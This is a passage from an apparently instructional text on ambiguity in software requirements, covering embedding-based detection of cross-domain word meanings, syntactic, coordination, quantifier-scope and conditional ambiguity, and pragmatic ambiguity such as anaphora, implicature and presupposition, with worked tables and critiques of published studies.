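| Athletes' network | 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Medical device | 3 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Medical robot | 4 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sports rehabilitation machine | 5 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
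| Average | | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The method therefore did no better than chance when judged against the crowd workers' ratings. Ferrari and Esuli trust their own ratings more, with some reason. One worker rated "hull" as having exactly the same meaning in a sentence about geometry and one about ships, and others saw almost no difference between an ARM processor and a human arm. But one of the two researchers had seen the computer's ranking before rating the sentences, and neither was an expert in all the fields.

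The raters also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement for two raters, was 0.38 for the researchers and 0.09 for the workers. Ferrari and Esuli report higher figures of 0.83 and 0.62 when answers one step apart count as the same. That rule is generous on a four-point scale, because two people picking answers at random would be within one step of each other 62.5% of the time.

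The method can rank a word high because its contexts differ between fields, even when its meaning does not. "Consequence" ranked high because engineers and doctors write about the consequences of different things, and "Michael" came first for the athletes' network because each field has its own Michaels. Fankhauser and Kupietz (2019), in *Analyzing domain specific word embeddings*, found the same problem in a German corpus, where names of people, organizations and places accounted for most of the large differences between fields. The method also misses words with several meanings inside one field, such as "law", which in electronic engineering texts can refer to Gauss's law or law enforcement.

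Jain, Malhotra and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Ambiguity Detection using Linear Transformation of Word Embedding Spaces*, tried to remove the names. They assume that most words keep their meaning across fields, rotate the embeddings of all the fields into a common space, and measure how far apart a word's positions still are. In the light controller project, "Michael" fell from 4th place to 933rd out of 986. For mechanical design software, "thread" came first, which is plausible because programs and screws both have threads. However, "kingdom" rose from 975th place to 2nd, although programmers and mechanical engineers are unlikely to misunderstand each other over that word. Jain and colleagues did not compare their ranking with human judgement.

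Töws and Van Holland wanted a method that also works on small collections of text. They take one general-purpose set of embeddings, average the embeddings of the words that surround a term in each collection, and compare the averages. Their results correlate moderately with those from 2017, but agreement between two programs is little evidence that either is accurate.

Better evidence comes from linguistics. *A Wind of Change* (2019) uses 22 German words chosen to show different degrees of change between general and cooking texts, with human ratings of how closely pairs of uses are related. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) reports a correlation with the human ranking of 0.859 for a method based on neighbour lists and 0.800 for aligned embeddings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The comparison covers only 21 words,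 so the gap is weak evidence that one method is better, but both clearly track human judgement here. The task was easier than a requirements analyst's because researchers had already picked words that differ in how much they shift.

Older embeddings give "requirements" the same numbers in every sentence, whereas later models such as BERT and GPT adjust them to the surrounding words (*Practical Guidelines for the Selection and Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Techniques*, 2024). The later models can in principle separate the two uses of "law" within one field. Moharil and Sharma (2022), in *Identification of Intra-Domain Ambiguity using Transformer-based Machine Learning*, applied such models to ambiguity within a single domain. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes software that measures how clearly a model separates a word's uses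 by field. The software uses the field of a text as a stand-in for the word's meaning, so nobody has to label each use by hand. The risk is that a word can have different surroundings in two fields and still mean the same thing, as "consequence" does.

### A hard case: "active user"

Suppose a requirement reads, "The dashboard shall show the number of active users", and the document doesn't define "active". The site has four users with valid accounts. Ana is logged in now, Ben last logged in five days ago, Carla 20 days ago and Dev a year ago. The dashboard should show 1 if "active" means logged in now and 4 if it means having a valid account. If it means having used the site recently, the number is 2 with a limit of a week and 3 with a limit of 30 days.

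Being logged in and having a valid account are separate meanings, related in the same way as the two meanings of turning off an alarm. The first is about what the user is doing now, and the second is about a lasting status. This part of the problem is lexical ambiguity because a programmer has to choose between the meanings, just as a reader has to choose between the two meanings of "bank".

The recent-use meaning of "active user" is different because it has no settled boundary. The limit could be a week, 30 days or anything in between, and the English word doesn't determine whether Carla is active. So the term has several meanings, and at least one of them is vague.

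The dashboard has to show a number, so it needs a more specific definition than "a user who is active in some way". That broad meaning might seem to cover all of these meanings, as "cousin" covers both sexes, and it would be enough in conversation.

The answer also depends on the company. If the marketing department always counts users from the past 30 days and the finance department always counts everyone with a valid account, each has a settled meaning, and the two departments are in conflict in Dalpiaz and colleagues' sense. If everybody in the company uses the 30-day rule, the term is clear to them even though the document doesn't define it. The embedding methods would probably not flag the term in any of these companies, because they rank single words, and Jain and colleagues leave phrases to future work.

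An analyst therefore has to ask which meaning people already use. If those people have never set a limit, they must choose one. A glossary entry that defines "active user" as "a person who uses the site regularly" would rule out Dev, but the programmer still wouldn't know whether to count Carla.

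## Syntactic and scope ambiguity: grammar, quantifiers, negation, "and", "or" and "if"

A requirement is syntactically ambiguous when its words can fit together in more than one way, so a project team can agree on the meaning of every word and still build the wrong thing. Berry and colleagues describe four kinds, which involve groups of nouns, phrases that can attach to two parts of a sentence, words joined by "and" or "or", and omitted words.

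### Four kinds of syntactic ambiguity

In a noun group, the reader may not know which words belong together. One example is the requirement "The system shall log failed payment notifications". If a payment fails and the customer receives a message about it, the system must log that message if "failed" describes the payment, but not if it describes the notification. English is prone to this ambiguity because one noun can modify another without changing its form. Berry and colleagues found no equally ambiguous translation of "English grammar teacher" into Portuguese, French or German. A translator has to decide whether the teacher or the grammar is English, and may be the first person on an international project to notice the ambiguity.

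Attachment ambiguity occurs when a phrase can modify either of two parts of a sentence. Kamsties and colleagues give the requirement "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours." If "for the next 24 hours" modifies "weather", the product displays a forecast. If it modifies "show", the product displays the current weather continuously for a day. The forecast needs a source of predictions, while the continuous display needs only a sensor and a timer.

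Coordination ambiguity comes from "and" and "or". One form occurs when a sentence has a modifier and a single "and" or "or". For example, in a satellite company's requirement to measure "the outage of LEO satellites and terminals", "LEO" (low Earth orbit) may describe only the satellites or the terminals as well. If the company also has terminals for satellites in higher orbits, the interpretation determines whether failures of those terminals count. The other form, with "and" and "or" in one sentence, is discussed at more length below.

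Elliptical ambiguity occurs when a reader can't tell whether the writer has left words out, or which ones. "The system shall alert doctors sooner than nurses" could be short for "sooner than it alerts nurses", which sets the order of the messages, or "sooner than nurses do", which requires the system to be faster than the nurses. For comparisons, Berry and colleagues recommend restoring enough of the missing words to show what the writer is comparing.

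Attachment and coordination ambiguities are common in real documents. In *Using Domain-specific Corpora for Improved Handling of Ambiguity in Requirements* (2021), Ezzini, Abualhaija and colleagues examined 5,156 requirements from 20 industrial documents. They selected 21% for possible coordination ambiguity and 26% for possible attachment ambiguity. In about 57% of the selected requirements, two annotators either recognized an ambiguity or interpreted the text differently without noticing one. That would be 15% to 27% of all the requirements, depending on how many were selected for both types.

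The annotators were linguists, and engineers in the field might have had fewer doubts. According to Ezzini and colleagues, somebody who knows satellites would apply "LEO" to the satellites alone. Their software imitates such knowledge by collecting Wikipedia articles about a document's subject and counting which words occur together. It found about 89% of the ambiguous requirements, and about 80% of its warnings were correct. It detected ambiguity about 33% more accurately than it did with general texts, so knowledge of the subject seems to help with grammatical ambiguity.

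### The position of "only"

"Only" is a special case because writers and readers may follow different rules about which words it limits, as with the spam filter. The table shows what three similar requirements imply for three actions.

| Requirement | An editor deletes an expired account | An administrator deletes a current account | An administrator reopens an expired account |
|---|---|---|---|
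| Only administrators may delete expired accounts | forbidden | not covered | not covered |
| Administrators may delete only expired accounts | not covered | forbidden | not covered |
| Administrators may only delete expired accounts | not covered | forbidden if "only" limits "expired accounts" | forbidden if "only" limits "delete" |

Most people would write the third wording, which is the only one of the three with two plausible readings. Berry and colleagues quote an essay in which Peter Neumann produces 15 versions of the sentence "I said he thought secret users may write secret data" by moving "only" through it. In a specification for a secure system, the difference between "may write only secret data" and "only secret users may write" affects who can leak which data.

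They want writers to follow the strict rule, which professional writers can do. In the first chapter of a United States tax guide, 24 of the 27 uses followed the rule, and the other three were harmless because their strict meaning made no sense. But the rule doesn't help readers who don't know the writer follows it, so it is safer to add a second sentence that states the prohibition ("They may not delete current accounts").

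### "And" and "or" in one sentence

Another of Davis's examples concerns an alert. An aircraft shall raise one if it isn't friendly "and has an unknown mission or the potential to enter restricted airspace" in the next five minutes. Let N mean that the aircraft is non-friendly, U that its mission is unknown, and P that it could enter the airspace in that time. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the conditions can be grouped in two ways:

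- Loose: (N ∧ U) ∨ P. Any aircraft that could soon enter the airspace raises an alert, and so does a non-friendly one with an unknown mission.
- Strict: N ∧ (U ∨ P). Only non-friendly aircraft raise alerts, and they need one of the other two properties as well.

Three conditions that are each true or false give eight cases.

| N: non-friendly | U: unknown mission | P: could enter | Loose grouping | Strict grouping |
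|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | alert | alert |
| yes | yes | no | alert | alert |
| yes | no | yes | alert | alert |
| yes | no | no | no alert | no alert |
| no | yes | yes | **alert** | **no alert** |
| no | yes | no | no alert | no alert |
| no | no | yes | **alert** | **no alert** |
| no | no | no | no alert | no alert |

The groupings give different results in only two cases, and in both the aircraft is friendly and could enter the airspace. The loose grouping raises an alert in these cases and the strict one does not. At an air base beside a restricted zone, the loose grouping would sound the alarm for the base's own planes all day. Tests with non-friendly aircraft cannot distinguish the two programs.

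The grammar favors the strict grouping. "The potential" has no verb of its own, so it reads most naturally as a second object of "has", and the loose grouping requires the reader to supply another "has". But in logic and in most programming languages "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a programmer who copies the conditions into code in their original order, without brackets, gets the loose grouping.

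Berry and colleagues show several ways to rewrite the requirement so that it has the strict grouping. A writer can put brackets around the last two conditions, though careful prose normally avoids them. A project can adopt the logicians' rule for all its documents, but the writer must then repeat before the last condition that the aircraft is non-friendly, and the rule works only if every reader knows it. A writer can also add test cases, such as one in which a friendly aircraft causes no alarm. This resolves the ambiguity if the tester chooses a friendly aircraft near the airspace, but not one flying away from it.

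Their other suggestion, an explanatory comment, goes wrong. According to the comment, a non-friendly aircraft gives no cause for alarm if it "has a known mission or is more than 5 minutes away". Consider a non-friendly aircraft with a known mission, three minutes from the airspace. The comment would let it pass, yet it raises an alert under both groupings. The comment should have "and" in place of "or", because negation exchanges the two words:

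¬(U ∨ P) = ¬U ∧ ¬P,

where ¬ means "not". The Handbook itself warns about this exchange when it compares two constitutions. The United States forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments and California "cruel or unusual" ones, so on a literal reading a cruel but common punishment is forbidden only in California. That its expert authors slipped on the same point in their own repair is a good argument for checking any rewritten condition against a table.

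The number of groupings rises quickly with the number of connectives, meaning each "and" or "or". One of them must apply last and split the sentence into a left and a right part, and each part then has its own groupings. With three connectives, there are two groupings if the first applies last, one if the middle one does and two if the third does, for a total of five. In general, *n* connectives allow

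C(*n*) = (2*n*)! / (*n*! (*n* + 1)!)

groupings, which gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for one to five connectives.

Not all of these groupings differ in meaning. If every connective is "and", the grouping makes no difference. "A and B or C and D" has five groupings but four meanings, because A ∧ ((B ∨ C) ∧ D) and (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) ∧ D are equivalent. Grammar and common sense usually rule out most of the other meanings. Even so, a writer who combines three or more conditions using both "and" and "or" should put them in an indented list or a table.

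Berry and colleagues list coordination under both syntactic and semantic ambiguity, and they classify the aircraft problem as semantic. This contradicts their own definition, under which a semantic ambiguity involves no structural ambiguity. They probably list coordination twice because a change of grouping also changes the logical formula, but the same is true of attachment, which they list only once. Coordination fits better under syntactic ambiguity alone, where Gervasi and colleagues put it.

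### The scope of "all", "a" and "not"

Some sentences have one grammatical structure but correspond to two logical formulas. The cause is usually a quantifier, a word such as "all", "each" or "a" that indicates how many things a statement covers. A quantifier's scope is the part of the statement it governs. In a scope ambiguity, it is unclear which of two quantifiers governs the other.

Kamsties and colleagues use the requirement "All sections have a hallway", about the sections of a building. With ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is at least one", its readings are:

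- Shared: ∃*h* ∀*s* has(*s*, *h*). There is a hallway that every section has.
- Separate: ∀*s* ∃*h* has(*s*, *h*). Every section has some hallway, perhaps a different one each time.

The shared reading entails the separate one, since a hallway that serves every section gives each section a hallway. The converse is false, because the north and south sections could have different hallways. A programmer who assumes the shared reading would store one hallway for the whole building, while one who assumes the separate reading would store a hallway with each section. The second program can also describe a building with a shared hallway, if the user enters the same hallway for every section, but the first can't describe a building with two. Storing a hallway with each section is therefore safer for a programmer who has nobody to ask, although the program would then accept plans with separate hallways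 even if the requirement was for a shared one.

The entailment fails when the requirement calls for exactly one thing, as in "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch." Suppose switch A controls both lights in a room and switch B also controls the left one. Exactly one switch controls every light, but the left light has two switches. If each light has its own switch instead, every light has exactly one, but no switch controls them all. One switch for the whole room satisfies both formulas, but a customer who wants to turn the lights off separately needs a different switch for each light, and neither formula requires that.

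"A" can itself mean "every". Berry and colleagues point out that "An office has a door" means that every office has some door. They recommend "each" with a singular noun for a property of the individual members of a group, and "all" for a property of the group as a whole. A bare plural can have either meaning. "Students enroll in six courses per term" and "Students enroll in hundreds of courses per term" have the same form, but readers can tell from the numbers that the first is about each student and the second about the whole student body. In "Members may reserve 20 seats per concert", 20 could be the limit for each member or the total the club sets aside for all members.

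"Not" adds a further possibility. If a requirement reads "All uploaded files are not visible to guests", the writer may mean that guests can see none of the files, or that they can't see every one:

- None: ∀*x* ¬visible(*x*)
- Not every: ¬∀*x* visible(*x*), which is equivalent to ∃*x* ¬visible(*x*)

| Files visible to guests, out of three | "None" | "Not every" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
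| 1 or 2 | violated | satisfied |
| 3 | violated | violated |

"None" entails "not every" as long as there is at least one file. A programmer who reads the requirement as "none" hides every file, while one who reads it as "not every" has to ask which files to hide, and that question would probably reveal the misunderstanding.

The Handbook accepts "All electrical appliances are not allowed in the pool area" as a correct way to ban every appliance, but the sentence can also mean that not every appliance is allowed, as in the proverb "All that glitters is not gold". It criticizes a real hotel sign, "Any electrical appliance is not allowed in the pool area", arguing that this literally forbids only some appliance, so guests already comply because millions of appliances are at home. Nobody would read the sign that way, but "No electrical appliance is allowed" is just as easy to write and has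 only one reading.

A "because" clause after a negation causes the same problem. "The alarm shall not sound because a door is open" could mean that an open door silences the alarm, or that an open door isn't enough to set it off. If a room fills with smoke while a door is open, the alarm stays silent under the first reading but sounds under the second.

### An experiment on quantifiers

People sometimes misread sentences with quantifiers even when only one reading is correct. *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang, 2020) compared affirmative wordings such as "at least" with negative ones such as "no less than". Its web experiment used one affirmative and one negative sentence for each of nine quantities. Participants read all 18 sentences in random order and matched each to one of three pictures. Fifty-one people finished, nearly all with a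 background in computer science, and only 5.9% were native speakers of English.

Participants made significantly more errors with the negative wording for "all", "at least", "less than" and "exactly". For "all", 6.5 times as many participants got only the negative wording wrong as got only the affirmative one wrong. Participants made more errors with the affirmative wording for "more than" and "all but". They took significantly longer over the negative wording for five quantities and over the affirmative wording for two. They never rated a negative wording significantly easier than the affirmative one.

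The comparison used only one sentence for each wording, and some of the sentences were odd. The negative version of "all" was "No deficit of a machine is not provided in the database", which few analysts would write. The pairs were also not always equivalent. The affirmative sentence for "more than" contained a number, while its negative counterpart was about "not only defective machines".

Almost 60% of the participants answered incorrectly for "At more than 5 deficits the signal token turns red," and many of them chose the picture with exactly five. Winter and colleagues conclude that writers should prefer wordings that include the number they mention, such as "at least 6" instead of "more than 5" for whole numbers. The advice is easy to follow, but the error rate is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The sentence is an implicit conditional that doesn't state what happens at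 five deficits. A participant who chose the picture with five may have misunderstood "more than", or may have reasoned that the sentence doesn't rule out a red token there.

Winter and colleagues also report that only about 10% of their participants misread the affirmative sentence with "all" ("All registered machines must be provided in the database"). The sentence has a plural noun of the kind that Berry and Kamsties warn against, but it has no "a" for "all" to interact with, so the result does little to show that such plurals are safe.

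### "If" and the branch that nobody tests

Read literally, the requirement "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" makes the error a sufficient condition for the message (in logical notation, error ⇒ message) and leaves open what happens without an error. Many readers also take the error to be a necessary condition, so that the message appears if and only if there is an error (error ⇔ message).

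| Error detected | Message shown | Sufficient only | If and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | violation | violation |
| no | yes | **allowed** | **violation** |
| no | no | allowed | allowed |

Most programmers would show the message only after an error under either reading, but the reading affects the tests. A tester who considers the condition sufficient but not necessary has no reason to check the case without an error, so a program that shows the message on every screen would pass. This is a nuisance with error messages, but if the requirement is "If the user enters the correct password, the system shall open the account", a program that opens the account for any password satisfies the literal requirement and passes every test of it.

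One solution, which some requirements methods use, is to read every "if" as "if and only if", but this fails when two requirements have the same consequence. Suppose a second requirement is "If the user presents a valid fingerprint, the system shall open the account." The account would then open exactly when the password is correct and exactly when the fingerprint is valid, so a user could never have one without the other. *Towards Causality Extraction from Requirements* (2020) therefore treats such requirements jointly, as separate cases in which the effect should occur, so the account opens if and only if the password is correct or the fingerprint is valid. To write the negative test, the tester then has to find every requirement under which the account opens, and has to revise the test when somebody adds another.

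Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed professionals who write, implement or check requirements. The 104 who completed the survey interpreted 12 conditionals. Four came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, four came from NASA and European Space Agency documents, and four repeated the car door sentences with the events replaced by abstract names such as "event A". Each set of four had one sentence with "if", one with "when", one with "while" and one with "after". For each conditional, respondents said what happens if the condition does not occur, and when the consequence occurs.

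Of the 1,248 answers to the first question, 51% were that the statement doesn't define what happens, 46.9% that the consequence doesn't occur, and 2.1% that it occurs anyway, an option meant to catch careless readers. If every sentence had divided people in these proportions, two practitioners picked at random would have agreed about 48% of the time (0.51² + 0.469² + 0.021²). The division was close for every sentence but one, whichever of the four words introduced the condition. For that sentence, 80% considered the condition merely sufficient. Experience made no detectable difference, so training newcomers is unlikely to solve the problem.

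Knowing how the system works didn't bring agreement either, although it shifted the answers. When the sentences described a car door, 54.3% of the answers treated the condition as necessary, but when the same sentences used abstract names such as "event C", 55% treated it as only sufficient. People who know that a car door shouldn't open by itself apparently infer that it opens only under the stated condition. The effect was small, and the significance test probably overstates its certainty because it treats each person's 12 answers as independent.

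Readers also disagreed about when the consequence happens. Across all sentences, 29.8% of the answers placed it at the same moment as the condition, 20.1% immediately afterwards and 37.1% at some later point, while 13% considered the order irrelevant. "While" was the clearest word, and for one sentence that used it, 84 of the 104 participants agreed that the two events happen together. "When" was the least clear, and one sentence that used it drew 34 answers for the same moment, 43 for immediately afterwards and 19 for later.

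The sample limits how far these figures generalize. About 94% of the participants worked in Germany, and the same share were not native speakers of English, though the same is true of many people who read English requirements. Participants also judged isolated sentences, whereas a real specification might cover the missing case in the next paragraph. The survey asked how they interpreted the statement, not what they would build, so someone who answered that it doesn't define what happens without an error may still build a system that shows no message. The disagreement is probably wider among testers, who have to decide whether the negative case is a requirement.

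Fischbach and colleagues advise writers to state the negative case, for instance with "else", and suggest that test-generation tools ask people whether the negative tests are valid. The advice is sound for a single condition, but after several conditions a final "otherwise" can be ambiguous, as Berry and colleagues show. An example is "If the card has expired, show a warning. If the balance is low, send an e-mail. Otherwise, approve the payment." If a customer has an expired card and a balance that isn't low, the system approves the payment if "otherwise" refers only to the balance, but not if it refers to both conditions. Writing "If neither applies, approve the payment" would prevent this.

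### When most readers choose the same reading

Kamsties and colleagues think readers can usually resolve such ambiguities. They cite psycholinguistic experiments and argue that readers often prefer one reading once they have considered meaning and context. This is surely true of the weather requirement, which nearly everyone would take to be about a forecast. It also fits an exercise in the Handbook. Berry and colleagues rewrote 12 sentences from the specification for a building's lighting, most of which used "all", "a" or a plural loosely, and the specification's author confirmed that every new version matched what she had meant. She was not given alternatives to choose from, however, so she may have been inclined to agree.

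Steve Easterbrook, who had analysed requirements for the International Space Station, raised a similar objection with Berry and colleagues. They had criticized a summary of a California ballot measure which said that "only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized". Taken literally, with "only" limiting "marriage", it would outlaw friendship between men and women. Easterbrook replied that he couldn't imagine anyone failing to understand the intended meaning at once, so the sentence was not ambiguous. Berry and colleagues agreed that everybody would understand it, but answered that a court might still reject the wording, and that a careful reader of a specification who finds "only" used both strictly and loosely will begin to wonder which use applies in each sentence.

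A shared preference for one reading protects a project when it rests on knowledge that everyone has and the other reading is absurd, as in the examples of winged pigs and outlawed friendships. It does not help when practitioners are divided, as they are over "if", where each half may find its own reading obvious. Readers can also share a preference for the wrong reading. In the requirement about LEO satellites and terminals, statistics from general English favour the reading in which "LEO" describes both, and a programmer from outside the industry might well choose it too.

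Preferred readings also vary from place to place. A North American menu offered "a vegetable and salad or soup" with each main course. One of the Handbook's authors guessed that the vegetable was certain and the choice was between salad and soup, because both are served before the main course there. The same reasoning would not have worked in China, where soup comes after the main course, or in Europe, where salad does.

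When asked what the line meant, the waitress only read it aloud again with more emphasis on one word. The diner then ordered all three, and she settled the meaning by telling him to choose between the soup and the salad. An analyst can settle the aircraft requirement in the same way, by asking the customer whether a friendly plane three minutes from the restricted zone should raise an alert.

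## Pragmatic ambiguity: reference, context and what the reader knows

A sentence with clear words and a single grammatical structure can still mean different things to different readers, because part of its meaning comes from outside the sentence. Berry and colleagues call a sentence pragmatically ambiguous when it has several meanings in its context, where context means the neighbouring sentences, the situation, and what the writer and reader know and expect. Ferrari and Esuli list five levels of context: the neighbouring sentences, the rest of the document, the reader's knowledge of the field, the reader's common sense and the reader's viewpoint. An inspector can check the first two levels by reading the document, but has to know something about the readers to check the other three.

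### Words that refer back

Berry and colleagues illustrate referential ambiguity with the requirement "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze". "They" is an anaphor, a word that gets its reference from an earlier expression, and here it could refer to "the trucks" or "the roads". If it means the roads, the scheduling software needs a forecast of road temperatures. If it means the trucks, the software needs an estimate of when the trucks will freeze, and it could send them onto roads that are already icy.

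Almost everyone will choose the roads because they know that people treat roads to stop them from freezing, but the grammar alone doesn't show which noun "they" refers to. "The pumps shall drain the pipes before they freeze" has the same grammar, and "they" could refer to either the pumps or the pipes, since both can freeze. In a doctoral thesis, Ezzini cites estimates that nearly 20% of industrial requirements contain anaphors, though not every anaphor has two possible references.

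Omitted words can cause the same problem. In another of Berry and colleagues' examples, "If the ATM accepts the card, the user enters the PIN" comes just before "If not, the card is rejected." The reader has to complete "if not", and the missing condition could be that the machine doesn't accept the card, that the user doesn't enter the PIN, or something from earlier in the document. Suppose a customer inserts a valid card but doesn't enter the PIN. The machine will return the card if the programmer thought of this case, but if the programmer thought only of invalid cards, the program has no rule for it and the machine may keep waiting.

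Gervasi and colleagues give an example from an interview with a property valuer, who searches for similar properties and then compares them with the one she is valuing. She complained that "this work" takes a lot of time. The analyst assumed that she meant the comparison, but she meant the search. Software that automated only the comparison would not have solved her problem.

### Words that point to a time or place

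Words such as "now" and "here" are deictic, meaning they point to something in the situation. They become unclear when they could point to more than one thing, which easily happens in requirements because people write, build and use software at different times and in different places.

Suppose a contract signed in March requires that "the app shall run on the current version of the operating system". Version 14 is current in March, but version 15 comes out before the supplier delivers the app in November. "Current" could mean version 14, version 15, or whichever version is newest when somebody uses the app. Under the last reading, the supplier has to keep updating the app for years. "Today" can also be ambiguous. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Tokyo, it is 11 p.m. on Monday for a server that runs on UTC, the international time standard, so a page of "today's orders" could list Monday's or Tuesday's.

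A pronoun can refer to something already mentioned or to something the speaker is pointing at. In Berry and colleagues' sentence "Every student thinks she is a genius", "she" could be each student in turn or one particular woman. Pointing is common in conversation. Gervasi and colleagues imagine a customer who holds up a paper business card and says, "I want this transferred." An analyst in the room can see the card and ask whether "this" includes the picture on it, but a programmer who has only the written notes can't.

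### Links between requirements

A requirement can be clear on its own but unclear in relation to others. Kamsties and colleagues call this discourse ambiguity. In their Tamagotchi requirements, the electronic chicken is born when the user pulls a paper strip, and it changes form after its first night. A later requirement begins "After 2 days" and describes the next change, but the two days could start at birth or at the first change. If the chicken is born at noon on Monday and first changes at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the next change is due at noon on Wednesday under the first reading and at 8 a.m. on Thursday under the second. The user must also "play at least twice a day" to give the chicken a friendly character. Another requirement lets users abort a game, so it is unclear whether an aborted game counts.

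Their most serious example comes from the safety system of a nuclear power plant. When the pressure falls below a "low" threshold, the system sends a signal that starts a safety injection. An operator can block the signal with one button and lift the block with another. A third requirement allows a manual block "if and only if the pressure is below a 'permit' threshold". "Manual block" could mean pressing the button or the blocked state that follows. The table shows the difference, with invented thresholds of 100 for "low" and 120 for "permit".

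| Event | Pressure | If the rule limits pressing the button | If the rule limits the blocked state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "Block" | 110 | block begins | block begins |
| Pressure recovers | 130 | block continues | block ends |
| Pressure falls sharply | 90 | **no signal** | **signal** |

A tester who checks only that the button works at 110 and not at 130 would pass both programs. To find such ambiguities, Kamsties and colleagues ask inspectors to list every other requirement that affects each requirement and to explain how. If an inspector can't tell which requirement another one refers to, or how the two are related, the text may be ambiguous.

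### Implicature: when silence excludes something

The Handbook leaves out conversational implicature, but its advice on writing requirements relies on it. Berry and colleagues recommend "inverse requirements", which state what the product will not do. Their example is a vending machine that "offers refreshing drinks". They add that it "does not offer tea, coffee, and alcoholic drinks" and conclude that it most likely sells fizzy drinks, fruit juice and water.

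But neither sentence mentions juice. The reader infers that juice is allowed because the writer listed the forbidden drinks and left juice out, which is an implicature. The same inference would allow hot chocolate, which might surprise a customer who banned tea and coffee to save the cost of a heater. Courts sometimes reason this way about contracts and statutes, under the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (mentioning one thing excludes the other).

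How strongly readers draw the inference depends on what they know about the subject:

| Requirement | Case it leaves out | Would readers think the case is excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurses may read a patient's record" | a receptionist | probably |
| "Nurses may read a patient's record" | a doctor | probably not, because doctors need the record |
| "The phone shall store 100 contacts" | a 101st contact | probably not, because 100 sounds like a minimum |
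| "Customers may pay by card or bank transfer" | a gift voucher | some would |

The voucher is the dangerous case because one programmer will reject it and another will accept it, and a tester has to decide which of them made a mistake. The disagreement over "if" has a similar cause, and the near-even split among practitioners is good evidence that implicature matters in requirements. A project can avoid the problem with a general rule, such as forbidding any access the document doesn't grant.

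### Presupposition: when a requirement assumes a feature

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and negating the sentence doesn't remove it. "The system shall stop printing phone numbers on receipts" and "The system shall not stop printing phone numbers on receipts" both presuppose that the system prints them now. Berry and colleagues don't include presupposition in their list of omitted topics, but it can mislead a programmer much as implicature can.

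For example, a requirement might read, "The export button shall also produce PDF files." If the program already has an export button that produces spreadsheets, this is a small change. If it has no export button, one programmer might build the button and guess which other format "also" refers to. Another might assume that a different team is building the button and wait for it. Both programmers understand the words the same way but disagree about which facts the writer had in mind.

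In conversation, the other person can correct a false presupposition. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, describes an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the pictures were in .jpg or .tiff format, and the customer replied that there was no digital archive. Many of the pictures existed only on paper, which the customer hadn't thought worth mentioning. If the analyst had written "The system shall import the archive's image files" without asking, a programmer could have spent weeks writing an import function for an archive that didn't exist.

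### Knowledge of the application, the system and the project

The requirements-specific types of ambiguity depend on what readers know about the project. This knowledge can add readings, as with the dial tone, or remove them. In an example from Kamsties and colleagues, network protocol software must request a disconnection if a timer expires before a certain message arrives. Under the requirement's next sentence, the software cancels the timer when the message arrives. Grammatically, that sentence could be read as applying only after the timer has expired, but anyone who knows how timers work will reject that reading, because cancelling an expired timer has little point.

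System-domain ambiguity often appears when somebody turns prose into a model of the software. The aircraft requirement with "and" and "or" also contains the phrase "raise an alert", which could mean a single warning when the condition becomes true or an alarm that continues for as long as it stays true. Brackets would fix the grouping of the conditions but not this. In "Each person has a social security number", the number could be a detail in the person's record or a separate record linked to the person. If the program behaves the same either way, the designer can choose without asking the customer. But the choice matters if the program has to keep a number on file after deleting the person.

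Development-domain ambiguity can lead to a more dangerous mistake. In the lift-door example, if the hardware engineers expect the software to keep the doors shut between floors and the programmer relies on a mechanical lock, nothing stops the doors from opening while the lift is moving. If both build a safeguard, the lift is safe but costs a little more. Kamsties and colleagues report that this ambiguity is common in German requirements documents. American documents often reserve "shall" for requirements and "will" for facts about the surroundings, which prevents the ambiguity as long as readers know the convention.

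### The water tank

The pump requirement shows how much can depend on knowledge of the application. Suppose a sensor measures the level once a second and the program uses the last five measurements. The table compares the four readings of "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds" on three sets of measurements, where "off" means the pumps stop and "on" means they keep running.

| Reading | 98, 103, 98, 104, 101 | 99, 99, 99, 104, 104 | 98, 98, 100, 102, 102 |
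|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100.8, off | 101, off | 100, on |
| Median | 101, off | 99, on | 100, on |
| Root mean square | 100.83, off | 101.03, off | 100.02, off |
| Minimum | 98, on | 99, on | 98, on |

With the first set, only the minimum leaves the pumps running, and no two readings give the same results for all three sets.

The engineers' choice of the minimum is understandable because it fits the word "remains" and, as Berry and colleagues note, is the easiest to program. The program can start a timer when the level rises above 100 and reset it whenever the level falls back. But in large, rapid waves, the timer keeps restarting.

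Kamsties and colleagues describe the root mean square, which Berry and colleagues prefer, as the standard interpretation in many other areas of engineering. But it is an odd measure of height. It satisfies

(root mean square)² = mean² + variance,

so it barely differs from the mean when the waves are small compared with the level, as in the table. It also depends on where the gauge has its zero. Levels of 97.9, 97.9, 99.9, 101.9 and 101.9 metres have a root mean square of 99.92, which leaves the pumps on. If the gauge starts at a mark 90 metres up, the same water measures 7.9, 7.9, 9.9, 11.9 and 11.9 against a limit of 10. The root mean square is then 10.06, which turns the pumps off.

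The mean doesn't have this problem, and it is a sensible choice if the danger is too much water in the tank. If the danger is waves spilling over the edge, the program should use the maximum, which is not one of the four interpretations. A programmer who knows about the waves can therefore notice the ambiguity, but also has to know what the limit is for to resolve it.

### Programs that imitate different readers

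Ferrari and Gnesi (2012), in *Using collective intelligence to detect pragmatic ambiguities*, proposed finding such problems by simulating readers with different knowledge. Ferrari, Lipari and colleagues (2014), in *Pragmatic ambiguity detection in natural language requirements*, tested a version of the idea on real requirements. The method works as follows:

1. Collect documents about the field with a web search engine, and build each artificial reader from different documents.
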